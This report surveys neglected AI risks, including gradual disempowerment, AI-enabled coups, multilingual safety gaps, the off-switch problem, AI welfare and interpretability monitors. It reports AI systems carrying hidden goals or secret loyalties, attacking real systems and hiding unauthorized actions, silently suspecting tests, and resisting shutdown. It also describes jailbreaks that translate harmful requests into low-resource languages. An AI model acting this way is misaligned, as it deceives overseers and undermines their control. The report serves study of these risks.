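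The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that such harms could add up to a catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her scenario, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights each weaken society until it collapses. A company that tracked only one of these harms might see nothing that justified an emergency response.

### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

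Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system tries to take it from them. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
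3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich through automation, for example, can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
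6. If the drift continues everywhere, people lose the power to direct resources or affect events, perhaps for good, and may not be able to keep themselves alive.

The opening premise is generous to today's institutions. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But the argument holds even if today's institutions aren't good, as long as they could become much worse.

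Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends mainly on the claim that institutions look after people because they need them. The closest real example they offer is the rentier state, a country that lives on income from a resource such as oil. A government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens' work has less reason to give them a say. Political scientists disagree about how far oil causes autocracy, though, and Norway, a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Pensioners are another difficulty for the claim. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Votes can apparently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while most other voters still work, but no country has yet tested whether they would do so if hardly anyone worked.

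The third step is weaker than it looks, because losing wages is different from losing all economic power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the capital. Suppose half of a country's population owns no capital. After full automation, all income would still go to people, but that half would get none of it unless the government taxed the owners. On this view, the likely result is an extreme concentration of power among humans, which is bad but different from the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear most.

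They could reply that an owner who can't follow what AI advisers do with the money has power only in name. This reply depends on AI being at least partly misaligned, because the owner's lack of understanding matters only if the advisers serve the owner badly. The critic guesses that a future in which developers solve alignment and every human still loses power is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

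The critic finds a version with imperfect alignment more convincing. In it, hundreds of companies sell AI systems that don't seek power but flatter their users and sometimes pursue pointless goals of their own. Customers come to prefer systems that play down the problem. People who object use less AI, so they own a shrinking share of the economy.

The critic agrees with Kulveit and colleagues on the fourth step, which concerns culture. Until now, a group whose beliefs stopped it from feeding itself would die out or lose to its neighbours, but that limit on culture will weaken once machines do the work. The critic still expects some self-correction, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish. This may be slow, as it was with cigarettes, which were a mass habit for decades before most smokers knew that they caused lung cancer.

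Jedlička's main objection concerns the fifth step. He notes that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both describe feedback that makes each problem worse and leave out feedback that would restrain it. People who lose their jobs or distrust a new technology can organise, and he thinks major social conflict is more likely than a quiet slide. He doesn't find this comforting, because he expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious disruption, which he calls a "social singularity". People have often changed how a technology spread, which supports his objection. But strikes work because employers need workers, so if the third step is right, the opposition he describes would lose one of its main means of pressure.

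The final step depends on whether people can reverse course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests looking at what would happen if they tried, whatever their legal right to do so. A hospital might have the authority to switch off the AI that runs its drug supply but be unable to because nobody on the staff remembers how to manage without it. Backup systems, rehearsed handovers and staff who keep their skills make it easier to reverse course.

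The critic would postpone most research on the problem, since a slow danger gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. That is a sensible reason for a researcher to work on a faster danger first, but not for a hospital to let its backup skills lapse. Governments, more than laboratories, would also have to carry out much of what Kulveit and colleagues recommend, such as taxing income from AI and requiring human oversight of important decisions. The critic worries that some of these measures would stop people from handing decisions to well-aligned systems that would decide better.

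### Seizing power with AI

Power could also become concentrated because somebody sets out to take it, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in a report summarised in the post *AI-Enabled Coups*. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and can fall if enough of them refuse to cooperate. The report concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. A leader with military robots built to obey only him would not need soldiers, who can refuse orders. A company's chief executive could also have AI systems make their successors secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass on that loyalty until it reached the systems an army buys. If only a few people had access to the best systems, others might be unable to detect this. The force needn't be large, since a few battalions have been enough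 for past coups when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

Part of this is already possible on a small scale, because researchers have trained models that hide a goal until a trigger appears. The rest depends on capabilities and military purchases that may never come about.

Technical agendas tend to leave out coups because they define alignment as a model doing what its developer intends, and a model that helps its developer overthrow a government fits that definition. Company frameworks mostly cover threats from outsiders, such as terrorists, or from the model itself. To include coups, a company's staff would have to consider their own chief executive a possible threat. A bloodless coup might also fall below a severity threshold based on deaths and financial damage, as election manipulation probably did at OpenAI.

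Technical researchers could still do a good deal. 80,000 Hours suggests training AI to obey the law, auditing models for secret loyalties, and adversarially testing the written rules for a model's behaviour to see whether the model would help with a power grab. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed ranked power centralization second among their concerns, but 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on power centralization driven by AI. It also knew of one public round of grants by September 2025, worth $4 million.

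The workforce is small partly because it is defined narrowly. Courts, election monitors and officers who teach soldiers to refuse illegal orders all make coups harder, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people work on power concentration in general. But those people can't find a secret loyalty inside a model, so the claim of neglect is strongest for the technical part of the problem.

It is less clear whether more people should work on the problem. 80,000 Hours ranks it among the world's most pressing, but advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly. Publicity could inspire ambitious people to try to seize power or start a scramble for it, and stricter government oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

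Davidson and his colleagues consider coups about as important as an AI takeover and much more neglected. They add that work on preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI one. A commenter replied that this figure could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose an AI takeover has a 30% chance of happening and would destroy all of the future's value, while a human takeover would destroy 10% of it and rule out an AI takeover. The expected loss is then 30% without a coup and 10% with one, so preventing coups would do harm.

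*AI-Enabled Coups* argues in reply that the risks of a coup and of an AI takeover are linked. A coup leader has to trust AI systems that nobody else is checking, which gives a misaligned system its best opportunity to take over. If the systems hand power back to the leader, alignment was probably working and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Audits for hidden goals also guard against both dangers. This is a good defence of audits, but it doesn't cover every measure against coups, and the report accepts that each one needs checking for its effect on AI takeover.

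### Psychological harm to vulnerable users

Some slow harms have already begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a privacy-preserving method to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for exchanges that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a severe risk of this. In some, Claude wrote complete messages about personal decisions that users seem to have sent word for word. In others, users treated Claude as an authority over their lives.

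A low rate can still affect many people. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, and if each had one conversation a week and one in 10,000 went badly wrong, that would be more than 80,000 conversations a week. The researchers also found that users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others. A developer who trains a model to please its users could therefore make the problem worse without noticing.

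The subject limited what the study could measure. It assessed the potential for harm in the text of conversations, but couldn't follow people afterwards or compare them with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. Risky conversations became more common over time in the user feedback data, but this could reflect changes in the model, in who uses it or in who gives feedback.

People outside AI safety foresaw that chatbots could cause delusions. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that brief use of it could induce delusional thinking in quite normal people. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. By then, AI researchers had shown that models tend to tell users what they want to hear. But the usual test for this checks whether a model repeats users' opinions,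 not whether it encourages their delusions, such as the belief that their neighbours are plotting against them. For some time, hardly anyone combined the psychiatric knowledge of who was vulnerable with the AI research on this tendency.

### Weaker protection in many languages

Chandran (2026) describes a second harm in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, a report for Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West. According to Digital Trends' summary of the report, companies set their safety standards largely in rich, English-speaking countries, and people elsewhere get less protection from the same products. It gives the example of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation has confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

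Digital Trends doesn't name the studies behind the report, but other research supports its central claim. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a review of 207 studies, reports that models produce harmful content 1% of the time in English and 35% of the time in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese, where instruction-following is also 20 percentage points worse. These numbers appear to come from a 2024 experiment in which Lingfeng Shen and colleagues sent GPT-4 deliberately malicious prompts, so ordinary users of current models probably see harmful replies far less often.

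The gap probably persists because of how developers build and test safeguards. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes researchers and developers in poorer countries who use off-the-shelf models with filters designed in English. Their users write in languages with little training data, or mix two languages in one sentence, as many Hindi speakers do with English. According to UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, multilingual AI systems can cost up to five times as much to use as their English equivalents and are harder to test with standard benchmarks.

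Safety researchers foresaw part of this. In 2023 a team at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When the team could try several of these languages for each request, GPT-4 gave harmful help 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. The result became well known as a way to attack models, and companies still tend to approach the subject that way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers help that models might give to weapons makers and hackers. It mentions a Singaporean exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got language models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages, but as evidence of cultural blind spots that might also affect those security risks.

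An AI company has a strong reason to stop a terrorist from using Zulu to get around its filters, because the attack could hurt anyone. It has less reason to make sure that a Tigrinya speaker gets the right drug, because mistranslation there harms a small and mostly poor group of customers. Better general models will probably reduce translation errors, but more slowly in languages with little training text.

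### Other fields and the case for resilience

Economists study automation and wages, political scientists study coups and oil states, and public health researchers study how products affect people's minds. Some safety researchers study slow harms too. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio and colleagues, has chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Its writing group included Kasirzadeh, Davidson and Hadshar, as well as Kulveit's collaborators Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. In 2025, ICML, a major machine-learning conference, published a version of the disempowerment argument, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

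These harms are therefore known gaps, and the size of each gap depends on how much the other fields can do without AI developers. Economists can measure wages on their own, but psychiatrists who study delusions linked to chatbots need developers to share conversation records and to make any changes to the model.

Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues go further. They see AI mainly as an amplifier of existing weaknesses in society, so they would put more effort into strengthening society and rely less on fixing models. Narayanan and Kapoor object, for example, to treating AI's effect on biological risk as an alignment problem. Good disease surveillance and vaccine production make a country safer from both natural and engineered viruses, whether or not an attacker used AI. Filters in one company's model don't protect anyone from an attacker who uses a different model without filters.

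Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is how little governments spend on this kind of protection. In 2019 an expert report warned that a respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person per year. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only part of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that gradual decline gets even less attention because people get used to it.

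This record supports the claim that resilience is neglected, but it also shows that resilience is hard to build. Voters reward politicians more for disaster relief than for preparation, and more research won't change that by itself. A few companies can change how their models behave within months, while strengthening hospitals, courts and newspapers takes many governments many years. Resilience also suits some harms better than others. Backup systems and trained staff are the obvious protection against depending too much on AI. But a clinic in Eritrea can't protect its patients from bad translations as well as the developer could by correcting them. Teaching people to distrust flattery is also probably less effective than building chatbots that flatter them less.

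## Problems that cannot yet be tested on existing systems

Researchers can already look for slow harms, but they have much less to observe when they study some other problems in AI safety. Some of these problems concern systems far more capable than today's, and some concern choices that nobody has faced yet. There is also no agreed test for questions such as whether a machine can suffer.

A preference for experiments can leave these problems neglected even when nobody doubts that they matter. Reviewers want to know what a paper found, and mentors want fellows to finish something in 12 weeks. A researcher can satisfy both by testing a current model, but trying to define a concept may produce no results for years.

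For its 2025 review, Arb Research took 13 theoretical problems, based on a list that the researcher davidad published in 2023, and counted how many current research agendas could help with each. Ten of the problems are listed below.

| Theoretical problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may carry over wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
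| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system could hack the software that monitors it | 13 |
| Systems with very different goals will all seek power and self-preservation | 8 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
| A system with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
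| A plan that would end the danger may be too complex for humans to check | 0 |

Researchers can study small versions of the top three now, for example by training a model in one setting and seeing what it pursues in another. The last three are much harder to test. Ease of testing doesn't explain every number, though. Researchers have already tested at length whether models resist shutdown, yet only six agendas bear on why a system would. The zero at the bottom may also be there because few people believe in that kind of rescue plan.

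### Wentworth's selection argument

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who favours theory, tried to explain this pattern in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He thinks most alignment researchers are working on easy problems that probably won't decide whether humanity survives. He takes this as given, refers doubters to other essays, and asks how it came about.

He imagines two newcomers. Alice takes up "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence visible to people is misleading. Bob takes up debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands her problem well enough to see that she is getting nowhere, and she moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob is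 producing something, but hard to measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones. Each year, 20% of the first group and 80% of the second get results and have their funding renewed. After two years, 2 people are still working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. These 34 people then mentor and review the next group, and they will naturally judge its work by the standards of their own work. This can happen even if all 100 newcomers thought the hard problems mattered more.

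Wentworth thinks companies select among ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build very capable AI also needs a safety strategy. If one respected thinker says alignment is incompatible with racing and another's views allow some racing, the executive will adopt the second thinker's views, probably in a version that allows even more.

His other explanation is psychological. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that a system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. Tampering could hide a failure completely, so researchers could neither learn from the failure nor train against it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies her choice, for example by reasoning that partial progress is useful or that near-term AI systems will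 solve the hard version.

The selection argument is the better of the two. It doesn't depend on what researchers are thinking, and Wentworth admits that it would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. We can therefore infer little about a problem's importance from how many people work on it. The argument about flinching is much harder to test, because Wentworth treats any defence a researcher offers as another rationalisation.

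### The case for working where there is feedback

One reviewer of Wentworth's essay on LessWrong replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation of tractable problems. A recruit who would make no progress on a problem adds nothing by working on it, however important it is. The reviewer also cited the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. On this view, Wentworth holds alignment research to a standard that few sciences meet.

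Wentworth answers that tractability depends on who is trying. He says physicists who understand the hard problems tend to see at once how to start on them, and that the work takes roughly the skill of a physicist with a doctorate. He blames the shortage of such people on recruiting through university effective altruism clubs, which mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He would recruit physicists instead and give them a community largely separate from the existing field. Funders could try this fairly cheaply. His evidence so far is mostly his impression of people he has met, notably at the theory conference ILIAD. The hostile reviewer says he is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows.

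*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts Paul Christiano's attempt to solve alignment through mathematical arguments. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that alignment will probably be no different.

That record is impressive, but most of it comes from making systems more capable, where a failed idea shows up as a bad score. In Carol's problem, the score itself can't be trusted. Experiments may therefore be the best guide to most of alignment but still a poor guide to the part that worries Wentworth most.

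Current models now show failures that were once only theoretical, which strengthens the empirical researchers' case. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described how Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was building a deceptive version of Claude. The model had a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and Hubinger wanted to know whether standard training would remove it. His colleague Jared Kaplan warned him not to assume the answer, since training might remove simple deception just because it is inefficient.

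By 2026 researchers no longer had to build every example themselves. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its staff found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that they confirmed such findings with independent methods. AI agents have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide their unauthorized actions.

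Theorists warned about deceptive systems long before anyone could study one, which suggests that theory has some value even without experiments. But it took experiments to show which of the predicted failures occur, in which models, and how often.

Many empirical researchers also accept that their methods may not carry over to systems much more capable than people. Davis's 2026 column *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, which takes its title from a goal in an Anthropic report, quotes Hubinger as writing publicly that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A common hope is that well-behaved near-term systems will help produce such a plan. This could work wherever people can check an answer more easily than they can find it, so the hope deserves more credit than Wentworth gives it when he counts it among Carol's excuses. A computer can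 check a mathematical proof, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a proposed definition of "goal" is the right one.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the attempt to work out, mostly with mathematics, what goals and agency are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, developed and promoted it.

One long-standing puzzle concerns the off switch. Suppose a system scores 100 points for finishing a task and nothing if somebody switches it off first, which has a 10% chance of happening. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 = 90 points. Disabling the switch removes that risk but takes effort that lowers the score by 1 point, for an expected score of 99, so the system disables it.

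The obvious repair is to give the system points for being switched off:

- At 100 points, it scores the same whether or not anyone switches it off, so it has no reason to spend a point on disabling the switch. It also has no reason to spend a point on mending a broken one.
- At 110 points, it does better by getting itself switched off, perhaps by alarming its operators.
- At 80 points, it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98 points if it leaves the switch alone, so it still prefers to disable it for 99.

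No single reward gives the system the goal its designers intend, which is to keep its off switch working and leave the decision to use it entirely to them. The theoretical question is whether some other kind of goal would do so.

An experiment on a current model can usefully show how often that model resists shutdown. It can't easily show whether the calculation applies, because nobody knows whether a language model has a stable goal in the relevant sense, or whether a more capable successor would. A critic could fairly say that the calculation therefore has no use until someone connects it to real systems. A defender could answer that the research is meant to make that connection.

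Another, more specific reason for the subject's small share of the field is the reaction to MIRI's failure. A commenter on Wentworth's essay points out that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. The commenter thinks the broad aims of agent foundations are still essential to any serious work on alignment. MIRI's failure is evidence that the problems are very hard, since few people had tried longer. But MIRI was one organisation with one set of ideas, so treating its verdict as final may overstate how thoroughly the approach has been tested.

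AI may also make theory more tractable. In *AI #197* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz mentions an OpenAI mathematics paper in which AI may have built new theory as well as solving an existing problem, although people dispute how original the work was. Agent foundations mostly lacks the right concepts, so an AI system that could supply them would help much more than one that only proves theorems.

### Human safety problems

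A machine-learning system that behaves well under its training conditions can fail under new ones. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, argues that people have the same weakness, and he calls the results human safety problems. People formed their values in a world where hardly anyone had enormous power and nobody had to resist an expert machine persuader, so those values may not hold up if people gain such power or face such a persuader.

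A hypothetical president sincerely wants to share the benefits of AI with everyone, and his AI systems do exactly what he asks. After twenty years of unlimited power and agreeable advisers, he no longer wants to share anything. The systems were aligned by the usual definition, because they obeyed him throughout.

Parts of this can already be studied. For example, researchers have searched conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort people's values. But nobody can run the twenty-year version in advance, and even if somebody could, researchers would disagree about whether the president's values had become corrupt or had matured. Settling that requires a view of what it means to change one's mind for good reasons, which is a philosophical question.

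In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai suggests why such questions stay neglected. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and governments can understand them, and he expects those leaders to hold back a system while such problems are visibly unsolved. Other problems are obscure enough that leaders may go ahead anyway. Funders and researchers also have more trouble seeing obscure problems, so fewer people work on them.

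He concludes that if leaders delay deployment only until the legible problems are solved, solving one of them brings deployment closer and leaves less time for the rest, so the work could do more harm than good. Making an obscure problem easy to understand would be almost as valuable as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution to it too. Critch made a similar point in 2020 about research that companies need in order to sell their products.

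One commenter doubted that leaders would delay deployment over obvious problems, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If obvious problems don't delay deployment, solving them doesn't speed it up, and Dai's argument that such work is harmful fails. Dai himself mentions Christiano's reply that work on today's legible problems may build the knowledge researchers need for the obscure ones. The same commenter suggested that some problems may be obscure because they aren't important, and asked for examples.

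A few days later, Dai published a list of them, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which includes the concentration of power after AI surpasses people, people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems that are competent at philosophy. Some of these are now fairly familiar. Many of the experts in the Delphi study worry about power centralization, for example, so a problem can apparently move from one category to the other.

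A stronger objection is that if developers build a system that accepts correction, people can settle the hard questions about values later, with its help. But somebody has to decide when and how to correct it, and that person's values may be flawed. In one of the elaborate remedies proposed in the discussion, 20 separate groups of philosophers would study the questions, a lottery would pick one group, and society would act on its conclusions only after 30 years, so that nobody had much reason to flatter or bribe them. It is hard to imagine a government agreeing to this, but the proposal shows that the problem is partly one of designing institutions, which people know something about.

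Dai hopes that future AI advisers will understand these problems even if today's leaders don't. That depends on the advisers being good at philosophy, a subject he thinks is also neglected because it is obscure. Researchers could start now, for instance by checking whether a model notices flaws in arguments for conclusions its user likes.

### The welfare of AI systems

Researchers disagree about whether AI welfare should be a subject of research at all. Anthropic has a team working on it and says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. According to Business Standard, the company announced in October 2026 that it would ban users from extreme and pointless cruelty towards its models.

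In W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Amanda Askell, who leads the team that shapes Claude's character, makes a cautious case for being respectful to a system that talks much as a person does. She thinks people should do this even if they believe the system isn't conscious, partly because they might be wrong and partly for their own sake. Being respectful takes very little effort and doesn't depend on any particular theory of consciousness.

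Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, believes AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks a model trained to believe its welfare matters will be very hard to control.

No existing experiment can settle whether models suffer. A model's own statements are poor evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them, and its developer can train it to affirm or deny having them. But researchers could already test whether exposure to the idea that AI welfare matters makes models harder to control. They could train two copies of a small model, add documents about the importance of AI welfare to the training of only one, and compare how often each resists shutdown or disobeys. The result might not hold for larger models, but it would be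 better evidence than predictions alone.

Such a test would also help with a newer dispute. According to Mowshowitz, the Center for AI Safety has published a paper proposing that developers "neutralise" AI systems by removing whatever traits might give them a claim to rights. He agrees that a developer who doesn't want such systems should consider not building them. But he expects that removing the traits would damage the models' abilities and alignment, and would set people and AI systems against each other. He fears this would make models harder to control, while Suleyman fears the same result from attention to model welfare.

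Suleyman's warning is about what developers tell models in training. Even if he is right, researchers can study whether models have interests without training a model to believe anything, so the warning isn't a reason to avoid that research. Researchers would, however, have reason to be careful about what they publish, because future models will probably learn from it.

Few people publish on AI welfare, and the harm could be enormous if models have interests, because companies run so many copies of them. But how much another researcher would help depends on whether anyone can make progress without a test for consciousness. Work on inexpensive precautions, like the one Askell recommends, doesn't need such a test, but work on what a model feels probably does.

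### Anthropic's 18-month horizon for interpretability

Interpretability is a large, well-funded field with many experiments, but the benefits of some of its research are also distant. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts work together. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

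Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but this is becoming less reliable because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that it could learn less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers may therefore need to look at the activity inside the model.

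Another reason is that real incidents need explaining. When Claude attacked real systems or tried to hide what it had done, investigators wanted to know what the model had been "thinking", which nobody can reliably learn from its output alone.

The team also has usable tools. The simplest is a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten describes with a toy network of three neurons. Researchers record the neurons while the model deals with cats in many contexts and average the results, which might give 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction, and a monitor can check how closely the model's later activity matches it. Using a direction for deception instead of cats makes the probe a crude deception detector.

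Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a more ambitious tool, the one that detected Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. One copy of a model learns to describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so investigators have to check them in other ways. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools of this kind, although Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

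The drawback is slower progress towards a full account of how a model works, which could support assurances that a monitor can't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an earlier essay that better interpretability could help developers set limits on the errors a model might make. He gave the example of mortgage decisions, where the law requires an explanation. A monitor can catch bad intentions that resemble those its designers had in mind, but it can't show that a model has no other kind. People would most want that assurance before trusting a system that could deceive them.

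The decision only partly fits Wentworth's description. The team did move from a distant goal to problems with quick feedback, but it did so because the failures had become real, and Lindsey says that a complete account has proved difficult. It is also keeping some basic research on how models think and how training generalises to new situations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar choice a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, its leader, Neel Nanda, cites Anthropic's work on models that suspect they are being tested as one of his inspirations.

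The right choice depends heavily on how soon dangerous systems arrive. Suppose a complete account would be worth four times as much as good monitors but would take ten years. The longer project is then better only if it has more than a 25% chance of succeeding in time to make a difference. Someone who expects dangerous systems within three years should choose the monitors, and someone who expects them in thirty probably shouldn't.

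Researchers also disagree about how hard the longer project is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued in October 2026 that researchers had come to believe networks were hopelessly tangled partly because of flaws in one old image model, where they could interpret almost none of the last-layer neurons. He could easily interpret at least 99% of those neurons in a model with the same size and training data but ordinary design improvements. If this holds for language models too, a complete account may be closer than most people thought when these teams changed course. Mowshowitz cautions that the most striking result for language models, a jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons, doesn't compare like with like.

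Anthropic can leave some of this work to others. Outsiders can't examine Claude's internal activity, so only Anthropic can build monitors for it. But anyone with enough computing power can study the neurons of an open model, as Cammarata did with Qwen3-32B. Researchers outside the large companies could therefore pursue a complete account of how such a model works, if a funder were willing to wait for it.

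## Ways of finding unrecognised risks

So far, this report has described only neglected risks that somebody had already written about. It's hard to say how good any method is at finding risks that nobody has written about, because nobody can count the risks a method missed. One rough check is to take a discovery that surprised the field and ask which methods would have led to it sooner.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports an unexpected result from fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model some extra training. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant that answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. When they asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should rule over humans or gave users dangerous advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time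 on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a broader set that the team had fixed in advance.

The effect nearly vanished when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone apparently didn't cause it. The team found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own trained habits, and the experts they surveyed had not expected it.

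### Checking a list against a catalogue

The easiest method is to compare one's own list of risks with other people's. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) helps with this by collecting 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. It sorts 1,506 of them into the 24 categories that experts rated in the Delphi study. Most of the rest were too vague or didn't fit its definition of a risk.

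A company can check which of the categories its policies leave out. OpenAI's May 2026 framework, for example, lists four risks, which fall under about five of the categories. The other 19 include multi-agent risks, AI welfare and power centralization. OpenAI left many of them out on purpose, so outsiders can use the comparison to decide what to ask the company, but it doesn't prove that the company made a mistake.

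The repository also shows how many frameworks mention each category.

| Category | Frameworks that mention it (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60 |
| Power centralization | 41 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26 |
| Competitive dynamics | 21 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16 |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 16 |
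| Multi-agent risks | 7 |
| AI welfare and rights | 3 |

The median framework covers 8 of the 24 categories, so a typical list leaves out two thirds of the risks that others have already identified. The lowest coverage figures are based on very few documents. Only two mention AI welfare, and one of those is a literature review from 2016. Five mention multi-agent risks, all from 2024 or 2025, and one of those, the report by Hammond and colleagues, covers nothing else.

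A risk that few frameworks mention isn't always neglected. Only 16% mention unequal performance, but that may partly reflect how Slattery and colleagues separated it from unfair discrimination, which is closely related. Competitive dynamics is a stronger candidate, since only about a fifth of frameworks mention it but the Delphi experts gave it one of the higher chances of causing a catastrophe.

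Comparing different kinds of documents can also show who is leaving a risk out. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, sorted governance documents from the AGORA dataset into the same categories. Power centralization was among the five least-covered categories, along with AI welfare and multi-agent risks. Researchers who write general frameworks name power centralization fairly often, but the people who write rules seldom do.

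A catalogue has the same gaps as its sources, and Slattery and colleagues chose their sources in a way that adds more. They searched only for documents in English and excluded papers about a single kind of risk or a single industry. Someone who discovers a new risk will probably write a paper about that risk alone, so the catalogue may not include it until somebody else adds it to a general framework.

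The categories have also changed as the collection has grown. Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 list of language model risks that had no category for AI systems pursuing their own goals, and added one when the first risks they sorted didn't fit. Multi-agent risks became a category only in the update that brought the total to 65 frameworks, according to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) dates that update to April 2025. Before then, someone who checked a list of risks against the repository would not have noticed that multi-agent risks were missing from the list.

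The repository would not have led anyone to emergent misalignment. Nearly half the frameworks mention AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, so a researcher would have considered that risk covered. The categories describe harmful outcomes, and Betley and colleagues found a new cause of a familiar one. The closest clue is that only 13% of the risks arise before deployment, compared with 62% afterwards. Slattery and colleagues warn that this emphasis could hide dangers that come from development itself, which is a reason to study training more closely but not insecure code in particular.

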